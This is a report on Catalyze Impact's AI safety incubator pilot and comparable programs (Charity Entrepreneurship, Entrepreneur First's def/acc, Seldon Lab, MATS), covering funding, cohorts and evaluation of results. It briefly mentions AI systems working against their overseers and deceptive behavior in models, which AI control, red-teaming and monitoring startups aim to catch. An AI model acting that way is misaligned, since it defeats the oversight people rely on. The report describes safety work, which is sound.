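# Catalyze Impact and Other Programs That Start AI Safety Organizations

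## Catalyze Impact: why it was founded and what its pilot produced

Catalyze Impact is a non-profit that helps people start organizations working on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It is one of a handful of groups in the field that try to produce new organizations, while most do research or train researchers. Its first full program, a pilot with eleven participating organizations, ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and ended in London.

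A program of this kind, called an incubator, takes in people who want to found an organization, often before they have a co-founder or a settled idea, and helps them find both. An accelerator comes later and gives an existing young team money, advice and introductions over a few weeks or months. Founders in both are usually working towards seed funding, the first outside money a new organization receives, whether as a grant, a donation or an investment. The two types can overlap, and Catalyze's pilot included at least one team that had started work before the program began. Both count as field-building, which means adding people, organizations or funding to a field instead of doing its research directly.

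### The argument for more organizations

In the second half of 2023, Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze Impact, and her colleagues Kay Kozaronek and Gábor Szórád asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. They argued that AI safety research had too few open positions, so talented researchers and engineers ended up working independently or taking jobs outside the field. Independent research is a poor option for anyone with a mortgage and a family, so senior people from other fields mostly stayed away. The team did not expect existing organizations to hire enough people to solve the problem, because growing is hard and some groups are right to stay small.

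Training programs made the mismatch worse because each round added more people looking for work. Ryan Kidd is co-director of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Kidd, who gave Catalyze a small grant and advises it, wrote on the proposal's page that many MATS participants wanted to found organizations, but most had no entrepreneurial experience and knew few suitable co-founders. A shortage of jobs is a reason to want more employers, but it supports an incubator only if would-be founders are held back by the lack of something an incubator can provide, and Kidd's comment is evidence that they were.

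The argument also depends on how much is lost when a new organization fails. The loss is little more than the funder's money if the staff would otherwise have had no job in the field, but it is considerably larger if they would have been the next hires at a good existing organization. In 2023, Catalyze listed among its own risks that the program might take time from talented people who would have spent it better elsewhere.

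The sharpest criticism came in November 2023, in a comment on Catalyze Impact's forum announcement, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, which named the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship as the program's model. The commenter, Joe, agreed that an ideal world would have many more AI safety organizations, but he wrote that starting many new ones, or helping them start through an incubator, wouldn't necessarily improve our world. He argued that the organizations that would do the most good are probably among the hardest to create, because their ideas are difficult to explain to funders. An incubator that makes founding a little easier for everyone would, he worried, mostly produce more of what people were already inclined to found. He wanted funders to guarantee two years of support, so that a team could spend its first six months looking for a new approach without having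 to close afterward. He still thought the program was a good idea. Catalyze thanked him and said it would consider his points, but didn't answer them individually.

Another commenter asked what would stop a safety organization from becoming one more company racing to build powerful AI, as the commenter thought the leading labs had. Someone replied that this history was wrong, because Anthropic, for example, had planned from the start to build large models. Catalyze said it would select participants for their motives, help them write charters that made a change of purpose legally harder, and help them vet investors and board members. Somebody then suggested that Catalyze keep an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, so that none would have much reason to become worth more than that.

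Catalyze Impact has since changed its view of what most limits the field. In a September 2025 hiring notice, it wrote that funding existed but the field lacked talented founders. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, similarly writes in *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), its advertisement for a salaried year in which to start something new, that there is more important work than there are organizations to do it, and more money than ever for ambitious projects. But Ronak Mehta, a graduate of the pilot, wrote when he wound down Coordinal Research in May 2026 that the funding landscape made him pessimistic about starting organizations at all.

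### The plan and its price

The 2023 plan was for a three-month program with up to 20 participants, some researchers and some generalists who could run an organization. Researchers had to bring a proposal for the organization they wanted to start. Catalyze would screen these and send the best to a panel of outside experts, who would judge how promising each one was, whether it had a clear path to impact and whether it could grow. Generalists needed about two years of project management experience and, ideally, would have already started a company or other venture.

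In the first month, participants would attend online workshops on topics such as managing research, raising money and hiring, and then do assignments together. The assignments would advance their proposals and help them find out whether they could work together. Everyone would move to London for the second and third months, ideally to the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an AI safety workspace Kidd had co-founded. There they would settle into founding teams and start building, with scientific, legal and business advisers available to help. Near the end they would present their plans to a group of seed funders.

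Catalyze put the cost at $635,000, or about $32,000 for each of 20 participants. More than half of that was for participants' living and travel expenses: $149,000 for accommodation in London, $146,000 for stipends of roughly $2,400 a month, plus travel and lunches. Salaries for four full-time Catalyze staff over eight months came to $139,000, and guest lecturers accounted for $15,000.

With at least $260,000, Catalyze would try a reduced version, and its proposal listed a drawback for each way of saving money. Moving more of the program online would make it harder to judge whether two people should found something together. With fewer participants, fewer would find a match. Cutting a month would leave founders very little time before their first fundraising round and would deter the senior people with families whom Catalyze hoped to attract. Asking participants to pay for their own rooms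 might keep some away.

By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised about $130,000, half of that minimum, and went ahead with what it called an adjusted version. It may have raised more before the program began, but its closing update does not include a total cost for the pilot.

The adjustments follow the list of warnings fairly closely. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, the 2024 call for participants, the first phase would run online through November and December and the second in London in January. A stipend was available on request. The call also added a decision point that wasn't in the original plan. At the end of the online phase, each participant had to choose whether to continue with a particular co-founder, and Catalyze then assessed whether the pair was ready for London. This was a sensible way to save money, because only people who had already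 tried working together went on to the expensive weeks. It also affects how to interpret the survey results below.

### The eleven organizations

More than 200 people applied to the pilot, which LISA hosted. In early 2025 Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations that had taken part, and each described its plans and how much money it wanted. Two of them, Wiser Human and Luthien, work on AI control, meaning methods for keeping an AI system's actions safe even if it is working against the people who oversee it.

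| Organization | Work | Founders listed | Legal form at the time | Sum it was seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Threat models for AI agents; tests of the safeguards against them | 2 | Probably non-profit | $400,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's company (then unnamed) | Agents and tools that automate safety research | 1 | For-profit | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Enclosure for AI hardware that detects tampering | 1 | For-profit | Up to $2 million |
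| Netholabs | Large-scale recording of mouse brains, as a step towards emulating brains in software | 3 | For-profit | No sum given |
| More Light | Protection and legal support for insiders at AI labs | 1 | Non-profit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Agents that automate safety research | 1 | Probably non-profit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | AI control software ready for everyday use | 1 | Non-profit | $500,000 |
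| Live Theory | Research methods that use AI to adapt theories to their context | 1 | Non-profit | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | Probably non-profit | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Simulations of brain-like mechanisms behind cooperative behavior | 2 | Non-profit | $475,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowship for safety-minded employees of AI labs | 2 | Non-profit | $264,000 for six months |

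Catalyze had advertised the pilot for technical research organizations, and the cohort turned out wider than that. More Light was protecting a person in a dispute with a major lab. The AI Leadership Collective planned to recruit 25 lab employees and help them carry out safety projects at work. (Within months its co-founder Cecilia Callas was describing a communications project instead, which is a normal thing to happen to a very young organization.)

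The list is a rough test of Joe's objection about selection, and the result is mixed. Lyra Research and Thibodeau's company had separately arrived at nearly the same idea, and Luthien set out to build a product from the AI control work of Redwood Research, an already established research group. That looks like the clustering he predicted. But few people would call mouse-brain recording or Live Theory's "adaptive" theories safe choices, and TamperSec's founder Jonathan Happel said that nobody outside the company had made progress on its problem. It is hard to conclude more from eleven cases without knowing what the same people would have founded without the program.

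"Incubated" describes quite different cases here. Happel had been working full-time on TamperSec since September 2024, before the pilot began, and also had support from other programs and funders. Mehta joined without an organization. He says the scoring model he built to compare possible projects for his application pointed him towards automated safety research. He finished the program without the co-founder he had been working with, then teamed up with Thibodeau. The table lists them separately, but together they formed one organization, Coordinal Research.

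### How founders reach funders

Catalyze Impact runs a network of potential funders for its participants rather than a fund that invests in them. Ahead of a first round in February 2025, it invited people to join two groups. The Seed Funding Circle is for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year to non-profits, and Catalyze thought $50,000 to $300,000 from the circle could get an organization started. The Investor Network is for venture capitalists and individual investors who can invest at least $20,000 a year.

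Each donor round includes three to six proposals, most of them from Catalyze's own program. Members either read the proposals and decide for themselves, or let an independent expert make grants on their behalf. A round takes two to ten hours, and Catalyze expected about two a year. Members don't have to give anything.

So founders get a chance to present their proposals to funders at the end of the program. Eight organizations were non-profits or leaning that way, and the first round had room for at most six proposals, so some may not have had even that chance. A pitch can still lead to funding later. Mehta and Thibodeau each pitched to a funder during the program, and the funder turned both down. Mehta thought this was fair because the pitches weren't good. In April, a contact at a shared office put him back in touch with the same funder. He spent about three hours on one email, and Coordinal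 closed an investment of $125,000.

### Results against the targets

Catalyze deserves credit for publishing its measures of success in the 2023 proposal, since few programs of this size set numerical targets before they start. The most demanding target was that at least 30% of the organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, which means four organizations in a cohort of eleven.

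The first sums were far below that. In its closing update on Manifund, Catalyze reported that Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 through the Seed Funding Circle within two months of its existence. Coordinal had raised $110,000 from members of the circle, and Wiser Human had $15,000 of the $400,000 it was seeking. Catalyze chose these three as promising examples, so they are unlikely to be the ones that raised the least.

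The target was probably already out of reach when the cohort introduced itself. Ten of the eleven organizations said how much funding they wanted, and only TamperSec asked for more than $1 million. For four to pass that mark, several would have had to raise a second, much larger round within the same year. Catalyze set the target when it was planning a $635,000 program that would attract senior researchers, and it had no equivalent target for the cheaper program it ran.

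By spring 2026, Catalyze was reporting that most of its organizations had raised six- or seven-figure sums, or at least $100,000 each, which is a decent record for such young groups. In that statement, Catalyze didn't specify how many had passed $1 million or how quickly, and it included organizations that joined after the pilot.

Catalyze aimed for three in five participants to meet a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. In early 2025, seven of the eleven organizations listed a single founder. But nine of the 16 named founders shared an organization with someone, and the Coordinal merger raises that to eleven. Some of those teams may have formed before the program, and Catalyze has not published how many people took part, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rate, which would be the most useful figure for judging a program built around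 matching.

Catalyze also hoped for at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years, or by early 2027. That target fits the original idea of a research incubator better than a cohort in which many were building software, hardware or fellowships.

### What the participants' estimates can show

Another 2023 target was that more than 80% of graduates would recommend the program. Catalyze instead reported other figures, all based on participants' own assessments. Participants estimated that the program had sped up the founding of their organizations by about 11 months on average. At the end of the online phase, 66% said their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, and 85% said the same at the end of the London phase.

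Participants had to imagine what would have happened without the program, and Catalyze had no comparison group to check their answers against. The founders had just spent three months with people they liked and were hoping for money from those people's contacts, which made it harder to judge this impartially. Their answers are still some evidence, since anyone who found the program a waste of time could have said so, and it seems most did not. But the 11 months is an estimate by participants, not a measurement.

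The rise from 66% to 85% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentage could have gone up even if nobody had changed their mind. At the decision point between the two surveys, participants without a promising partner could drop out and Catalyze could turn pairs away, so the people for whom the online phase had worked least well were presumably the most likely to be missing from the second survey.

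The 11-month figure is also hard to interpret. Catalyze described it in the closing update as the average acceleration for participants, but wrote in its September 2025 hiring notice that the program had either enabled the founding of an organization or sped it up by an average of 11 months. A founder who would never have started without Catalyze can't report a number of months. If Catalyze left such founders out, the average understates the program's effect on the group. If it gave them some large number, a few answers could account for most of the 11 months. Catalyze has not explained which it did or how many people answered.

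Individual accounts offer a little evidence of the program's effect. Mehta wrote soon after the program that he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, and the story of his application makes that believable. Jai Dhyani of Luthien said he had arrived with no idea how to build a company or a non-profit, and that within three months of the program's end he had more than a year of funding. No similar account is available for TamperSec, where the work was already under way.

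Catalyze had more than 200 applicants, so it must have turned down some who came close to getting in. It could have sent them a short survey a year later, asking whether they had founded an organization and how much it had raised. Their answers would have been better evidence of the program's effect than answers to any question put to its graduates.

### Catalyze since the pilot

In September 2025 Catalyze announced that it would run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. In the same notice it advertised for a program lead and a talent lead, who would be its second and third hires. It preferred candidates near San Francisco because it planned to open a US office by the end of the year.

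In spring 2026, Catalyze offered a different kind of program. Its program page, preserved in a copy dated 20 March 2026 as Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, described "highly customized" one-to-one support for founders. This included help choosing a problem, introductions to possible co-founders and experts, a stipend so that founders could work full-time, and connections to Catalyze's donors and investors. Founders could also join private sessions with people who had built organizations in the field, such as Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. People could approach Catalyze before they had an idea, as LessWrong's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a community list of such programs, also notes.

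Catalyze put its total by then at about 15 organizations, roughly four more than the pilot had produced. It does not seem to have announced a 2026 cohort as it did the first, so the extra organizations may well have come through individual support. Working that way would save the cost of renting accommodation and would not require 20 suitable people to be free in the same month. But the 2023 plan depended on bringing many potential co-founders together to try working with each other, and individual support would not do that.

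Catalyze has also run public online interviews with founders. Its *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI* drew 165 people, according to the event's page.

Catalyze's funding sources are only partly public. It has reported a $30,000 award from the grantmaker Lightspeed in August 2023, and it raised about $16,000 through Manifund, which it spent mainly on salaries before the pilot had funding. In 2023 it was also applying to larger AI safety funders and seeking money from wealthy individuals, but its updates do not name the donors behind most of the $130,000.

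## Charity Entrepreneurship, Entrepreneur First and Seldon Lab

Catalyze modeled its program on Charity Entrepreneurship, through which the non-profit Ambitious Impact (AIM) has started about 50 charities. Catalyze copied the co-founder matching and the introductions to donors but left out the first step, in which AIM's researchers decide what the new charities will do before AIM picks anyone to run them. Like Catalyze, Entrepreneur First and Seldon Lab leave that decision to the founders, but they are investors and expect a share of the company.

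### Charity Entrepreneurship

Ambitious Impact (AIM) looks for cost-effective ways to help people or animals that are supported by good evidence, then publishes a shortlist. It recommended six ideas for its February 2026 round. People apply as individuals, and most of those accepted choose an idea that AIM's researchers have already studied. For the September 2026 round, AIM turned away anyone who had their own idea for a global health organization.

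*Charity Founder*, a job advertisement from Ambitious Impact (AIM), described two months of full-time training, including two weeks in London, with a stipend of £1,900 a month. It also offered up to $200,000 in seed funding. AIM matches participants with co-founders, and the pairs pitch to a network of regular donors. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie (2025) gave the average seed funding as about £100,000. The funding is donated, so donors don't receive a share in the charity.

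In one recent round, Charity Entrepreneurship introduced four charities with a total of $696,000 in funding, an average of $174,000 each. First Embrace will train nurses in Nigerian hospitals to help mothers of underweight newborns with skin-to-skin contact and breastfeeding, practices backed by more than 20 randomized trials. Its founders projected that it would save 156 lives in the first year for $1,536 each. Better Season Project helps Kenyan savings cooperatives lend farmers money for water tanks, and Opal Health organizes village groups in Uganda to make childbirth safer. The fourth, Better Futures Guide, will evaluate charities that raise poor people's incomes. The evidence for its approach is the success of similar evaluators such as GiveWell, not trials.

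An AI safety incubator could not draw up a list like that, because no trial has measured how much a tamper-detecting enclosure for AI chips, for example, lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented. Catalyze therefore asked researchers to propose their own projects and planned to have experts judge them. *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, a retrospective on an attempt made between April and December 2023, reports that the team struggled to find suitable project ideas and very talented founders. The team hadn't tried a cohort in the style of Charity Entrepreneurship, though the retrospective describes that approach as promising.

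Savoie says that co-founders predict a charity's later success far better than the idea does. This doesn't show that Catalyze lost little by keeping AIM's co-founder matching without its screening of ideas, because most founders in AIM's program choose among ideas that have already passed that screening. If the screening removes the bad ideas, the differences among the rest won't predict much, however useful the screening was. The screening also affects who can found something. Savoie would rather have an entrepreneur with no research skills than a researcher with no entrepreneurial skills, and says academics have struggled in the program. AIM can choose founders this way because its staff have already done the research, while Catalyze needed researchers.

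Savoie estimates that about a third of the program's charities become leaders in their field, compared with perhaps a tenth of those started by other founders in the effective altruism movement. He didn't say how he defined a leader. He admitted that part of the advantage is reputation, since some funders he knows prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere. To that extent, the program moves money between charities without improving them.

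AIM has considered starting AI safety organizations but decided against it, and has never tried to start one. In October 2023, in reply to the forum question *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023), Savoie wrote that people had offered AIM money for this many times, but that he did not expect it to work on AI regardless of funding. None of the program's staff ranked AI as their top cause. He attributed this to something close to "epistemic scepticism", which roughly means doubting that anyone can know enough about such risks to act on them well. Another user asked whether he thought AI safety was important, and he doesn't seem to have replied. According to AIM, Samantha Kagel became chief executive in December 2025, but the priorities look much the same, and AIM has reserved its February 2027 round for animal charities.

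Some people in the field resent this. In *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead*, a forum user complained that AIM had entered the crowded business of backing startups before it tried to help AI safety. Several commenters replied that AIM's staff are free to disagree about what matters most. AIM may also be right to stay out. Oli, a speaker in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, has advised about two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the field where they wanted to incubate.

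AIM produced two AI organizations by accident. In 2021 it gave $175,000 to Training for Good, a new charity with no particular focus on AI. The charity ran six programs in nine months, on subjects such as negotiation and grantmaking, and then dropped them all, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*. It replaced them with a fellowship in European AI policy and another for journalists who cover AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $461,069 in grants under its program on risks from advanced AI, according to *Training for Good operating costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*. Training for Good later split into the Talos Network, for policy, and Tarbell, for journalism, each with a 2024 budget of more than $1.5 million, according to Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. By then, Talos had graduated 66 fellows, some of whom work at the EU's AI Office. That is a better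 result for AI safety than many deliberate attempts have achieved, but it didn't come from AIM's research into charity ideas.

### Entrepreneur First and def/acc

Entrepreneur First (EF, also written Entrepreneurs First) is a London investor that backs people before they have a company. Applicants don't need an idea or a co-founder, and they spend the first three months looking for both, according to Sifted. EF then funds some of the new teams and brings them to San Francisco to prepare for investors. In its first decade or so, it paired co-founders into nearly 500 teams.

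In May 2024, EF's co-founder Matt Clifford (2024) announced a small, single-theme London cohort in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, with the usual financial terms. Participants received a stipend for 12 weeks of living costs, and in return EF had the option to invest at the end. If it did, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company, valuing a firm a few weeks old at just over $1.5 million. It also invested another $125,000 through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. EF's SAFE also entitled it to any better terms the company gave later SAFE investors.

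The theme was defensive acceleration, or def/acc, which means building technology that protects against large threats, including those from AI. Clifford, who credited essays by Vitalik Buterin and Michael Nielsen, argued that governments can respond to a dangerous capability by banning or regulating it, which he called blunting the spear, or people can build better defenses, which he called strengthening the shield. He had spent much of 2023 advising the British government on its AI Safety Institute and leading negotiations for the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Back at EF, he decided that helping people start defensive AI companies was the most useful thing he could do in the private sector.

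Clifford ran the cohort himself from September 2024 and lined up advisers such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's vaccine taskforce. EF normally takes only individuals, but Clifford was willing to admit a very small number of existing teams to this cohort, and they would receive the investment at the start. Microsoft offered the startups up to $350,000 in cloud credits.

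The results of def/acc are hard to establish because EF does not appear to have published the cohort's size or a list of its companies. One of them was TamperSec, from Catalyze's pilot. EF presented about two dozen companies at its demo day in April 2025 without marking which had come through def/acc. Parakeet Security, which protects voice AI systems, and Mutable Tactics, which won a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition, would fit the theme. Other products on the list, such as AI companions for children and a tool for making video ads, do not seem to fit it.

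A second cohort doesn't seem to have followed. Microsoft's announcement invited people to register interest in future cohorts, but Clifford now describes def/acc as a program he ran in 2024. He has since joined Anthropic and become EF's non-executive chair. A lack of money probably wasn't the reason, since EF raised capital in 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 billion.

In the community list *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, Chris Leong raised the main objection to the theme. He pointed out that "defensive" is broad enough that a cohort could include autonomous weapons or medical diagnosis software. Such products generally won't increase the risk of human extinction, but they may not reduce it either.

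Clifford chose the breadth deliberately. He was worried about pandemics, cybercrime and nuclear war as well as AI, and he thought better defenses were "close to a free lunch" whatever one believes about regulation. AI was more central to his plan than the slogan suggests. He wanted tools to make a world with billions of AI agents go well, to protect governments from attackers with much stronger cyber capabilities, and to help people agree on what is real.

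The free-lunch argument is weakest for weapons. Clifford's own example was missile defense, which critics have long argued encourages the other side to build more missiles. For medical software the argument is sound, but it doesn't address Leong's advice, which was for people who want to reduce the risk from AI in particular. Still, investors paid for the cohort, so a def/acc company unrelated to AI took very little from the safety field unless its founder would otherwise have worked on safety.

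The closest thing to a follow-up was an AI security hackathon that two EF interns organized in 2025, in their second-to-last week. They ran it with BlueDot Impact, which offers courses on AI safety and paid most of the costs. Prince and Muthu admit in *Hacking away at p(doom)* that EF's managers had not exactly approved it. The interns called it "security" instead of "safety" to attract more people. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places, and a dozen teams had 12 hours to build something that would contribute to AI safety and could grow into a venture-backed company.

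First prize went to Crux, which rewrites code from C and C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. Second prize went to Socrates, an agent that generates conversations to draw out dangerous behavior in AI models, and third to SecureMCP, which guards against malicious instructions and leaks of personal data. Two people applied to EF straight afterward, which is a decent result for about £2,000 in prize money, though applicants may not go on to start companies.

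### Seldon Lab

Seldon Lab is a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco that takes only companies working on AI safety and security. Its founders are Finn Metz, who comes from venture capital and private equity, and Esben Kran, a co-founder of the AI safety organization Apart Research. The first batch, in 2025, was by invitation, according to Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety*.

For the second, Seldon planned to take five to ten teams for three months in person and invest up to $500,000 in each, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Founders choose their own idea, but Seldon publishes a list of those it wants, including limits on computing power, insurance for AI and ways to prove mathematically that software is correct. Solo founders can apply, though Seldon prefers teams, and it particularly wants people who have worked at OpenAI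 or Anthropic. The listing doesn't specify an equity stake, which makes the offer hard to compare with EF's.

It is also unclear how many teams received close to the maximum. Six teams at $500,000 each would cost $3 million. When Seldon Lab sought funding for its second batch on Manifund, it reported a $53,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the previous year and unspecified amounts from private investors. Manifund contributors were buying a SAFE in Seldon itself, so they would profit if Seldon did.

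The best-known companies in the first batch are Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses; Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI chips are and how they are used; and Workshop Labs, which builds personal AI models. Seldon says the batch has raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI.

On the Manifund page, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads a French AI safety center, asked how much of that would have happened anyway. Kran claimed that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that the companies would not otherwise have received. He also said that Workshop Labs had independently credited Seldon with the success of its funding round, and that Seldon had blocked a "predatory investor" who he guessed had up to a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years.

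The $565,000 is at most about 6% of the $10 million, and even with the Workshop Labs round added, Seldon claims much less than the headline figure suggests. Some of these companies also had other help. Andon Labs, for example, went through Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator, before Seldon's first batch. An invitation-only program can also pick companies that investors already like. Kran nevertheless thought Seldon's effect was "radically higher" than that of an equivalent non-profit accelerator, because the companies it helps can grow so large. That may be true, but it depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

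Seldon Lab showed its second batch to investors on April 16, 2026. It advertised six teams and named four: 0labs, WeaveMind, Gutenberg and Luthien, which had started in Catalyze's pilot. Their products included automated cyber defense for critical infrastructure, new approaches to AI control, and monitoring tools that Seldon said outperformed Anthropic's Opus model at 1% of the cost. Seldon doesn't seem to have published how much the six have raised since.

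### Can a safety company live off its customers?

Prince and Muthu base their general case for companies on the formula that impact equals magnitude times direction. They argue that people in AI safety worry a great deal about direction and neglect magnitude. A startup can draw on far more money than donors will ever give, and it can hire faster than a non-profit. An AI safety startup can also sell to the labs, and a lab that pays for a safety tool will probably use it, whereas it can easily ignore a research paper.

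Customers pay to avoid their own losses. A bank will buy protection against voice fraud, and a software company will buy a filter that stops its chatbot from leaking personal data. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the buyer, so no buyer has a reason to pay what preventing it is worth. A company that starts out trying to catch AI systems working against their users may end up selling the data filter instead, because that is what customers want and it needs revenue to pay salaries.

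The judges of the 12-hour hackathon asked for both safety and commercial promise, but two of the three winning products could be sold by founders with no interest in catastrophic risk, and an ordinary security firm might have made them. These products can still be useful, since secure code matters more as AI systems get better at hacking.

AIM has some evidence on this from outside AI safety. Its Founding to Give program selected 38 founders and launched 24 startups in two cohorts. The founders pledged to give effective charities half of whatever they made from selling their companies. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) announced that AIM would not run the program again for now. It concluded that companies that can raise ordinary venture capital while doing a lot of direct good are mostly in biotech, health, emerging markets, climate and talent.

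AI safety is missing from that list, but AIM had little interest in it, so the omission is weak evidence. The reasoning behind the list is more useful. Profit and impact go together where somebody makes money from the good outcome. Baas and T.K. give the example of health insurance, which makes it profitable to keep patients from returning to hospital. AI insurance, one of the ideas on Seldon's list, works the same way, because an insurer that has to pay for damage has a financial reason to prevent it. Laws that required labs to buy independent testing would create another such market. Without such a market, the founders themselves have to keep the company focused on impact.

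Prince and Muthu concede that this is "tough" but take reassurance from the several safety startups that already exist. Those startups show that founders can start such companies, but not that the companies will keep working on safety once they have investors. Seldon Labs is more candid, listing companies drifting away from safety-critical problems in its funding proposal as one of the most likely ways the program could fail. It argued that even then, funders would get several competent teams building tools close to AI security.

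Seldon's main protection was to help companies in its first batch re-incorporate as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated mission against shareholders' returns. Founders can cite this duty to an investor who wants the most profitable product, but it doesn't stop them from agreeing with the investor. Kran acknowledged that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategy than on other things, because the founders had strong opinions. He thought those opinions were mostly good, and for now they are probably a better safeguard than public benefit status.

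## MATS and the newer incubators

MATS, a program that trains researchers, has run since the winter of 2021–22 and had no track for founders until autumn 2026. Its alumni nevertheless founded some of the best-known organizations in AI safety, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. MATS's co-director, Ryan Kidd, was an early donor and adviser to Catalyze.

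### How a fellowship produces founders

A MATS fellow spends ten to twelve weeks on a research project under a mentor, with a stipend and free housing. About three-quarters of fellows then stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months. By the end, someone who wants to start a research group may already have most of what it needs: a research plan that a senior person has criticized for months, some early results, and colleagues they know they can work with. Funders give a lot of weight to a paper and a recommendation from a respected mentor because they have little else to judge a new research organization by.

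In 2024 MATS published a survey of 72 alumni, 46% of those from its first four programs. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator there and 54% a mentor or adviser. Mentorship was nominally the main attraction, but more alumni gave high marks to the other fellows (82%) than to the mentors (72%).

Several respondents had founded organizations, and they disagreed about how much MATS had mattered. One wrote that Apollo would not exist without it, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said almost the same in public. The respondent from Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, more than a year later. The respondent from Cadenza Labs said that probably no version of the organization would have happened otherwise. The founder of PRISM Eval credited MATS with saving more than six months and making the result much better.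 Like the graduates of Catalyze's pilot, these founders had to imagine what would have happened without the program. But they were asked about particular organizations, and the Timaeus answer at least shows that some respondents were willing to give MATS less than full credit.

Kidd has written that experienced researchers often found MATS critical for finding collaborators or co-founders, though he remarked in 2023 that most MATS participants knew few suitable co-founders. These remarks can both be true, because participants can easily meet other researchers at MATS but are less likely to meet someone who wants to handle payroll and fundraising, which is the kind of co-founder Catalyze planned to supply.

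### How many alumni became founders

MATS usually puts the share of its alumni who become founders at 10%, but its wording varies. In autumn 2025, MATS wrote that 10% of alumni who had finished before 2025 had co-founded "active" AI safety or security startups, including Apollo, Timaeus, Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. A few months later, in its call for summer 2026, MATS dropped the cutoff date and the word "active", writing that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. Kidd wrote in a forum comment that about 10% have "founded something".

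The differences in wording change the count. Ten percent of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by then would be about 45 people. But at least 98 of those fellows were in the summer 2025 program, which the earlier wording leaves out, so that wording can cover at most about 35. Both figures are counts of people, and two alumni who start a company together count twice, so there must be fewer organizations than founders. Without the word "active", the figure can also include founders of organizations that have closed.

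No one outside MATS seems to have counted how many of its alumni have founded organizations. The closest to a second figure also comes from MATS, whose review of one extension cohort of 36 scholars listed one co-founder by December 2024. That is well under 10%, but the scholars had finished only months before, and people often start organizations later than that. The 10% figure is plausible, and anyone could check it with a public list of names.

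Kidd, the co-director of MATS, doesn't claim much credit for the organizations its alumni have founded. He says he did little more for would-be founders than give a short talk in each program and invite them to come and chat, and he expects most were already interested in founding something. The alumni who answered the survey gave MATS more credit, probably because they were thinking of the whole fellowship rather than just his talk.

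### Kidd's grant to Catalyze

In late 2023 Kidd gave Catalyze $15,000 on Manifund, where he had a budget to award as a regrantor. Bos had told him that $5,000 would keep Catalyze going for a month. Kidd funded three months because he thought that was long enough for a larger donor to decide, and he didn't want the project to fail over a short gap in funding. His grant was nearly all of what Catalyze raised on the site.

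He published his reservations alongside the grant. Bos and Kozaronek had little experience founding or growing organizations, and nobody on the core team had much experience with AI safety grantmaking. He thought the advisory board and Szórád's years in business partly made up for this, but he told Catalyze to recruit another adviser who had made such grants. He also worried that the program might help projects that advanced AI capabilities more than safety, and suggested adding an adviser who could judge research that might advance both. He doubted that there were enough senior researchers to lead many new organizations right away, so he recommended a small trial before a large program. Catalyze did start smaller, though mainly because it lacked money.

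Kidd disclosed considerable conflicts of interest in unusual detail. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze. Kozaronek, who had co-founded Cadenza Labs, was a MATS alumnus, and Kidd expected many of Catalyze's participants to be alumni too. Funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved, so MATS would benefit if Catalyze helped them found organizations. Catalyze also wanted to use the offices of LISA, where Kidd sat on the board but drew no income. He said the donation was personal and not an endorsement by MATS or LISA.

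The groups were also tied through Catalyze's board, which included Magdalena Wache, a former MATS participant, and Stan van Wingerden, the chief operating officer of Timaeus. Such ties are to be expected in a field where a few hundred people know one another, but they make Kidd's support weaker evidence of Catalyze's promise than a grant from a stranger would have been. They also mean that MATS and Catalyze can both list the same organization among their successes.

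### The dispute over founders

In November 2025 Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay he wrote with ChatGPT and introduced as "a lot of hot takes". He argued that people in AI safety give researchers and prolific writers more status than founders, and often better pay and access to advisers, so people who could have built organizations do research instead or leave the field. He also blamed grantmakers for holding back young organizations, sometimes deliberately. He wanted career advisers to present founding as a normal path and funders to publish lists of organizations they would like to see.

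Kidd reported that applications to MATS from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. (*AI safety undervalues founders* originally put the growth in mentor applications at 1.5-fold, and Kidd later revised the figure.) A shortage of programs and employers could explain the gap, but so could many of the new applicants not being good enough, and the growth rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

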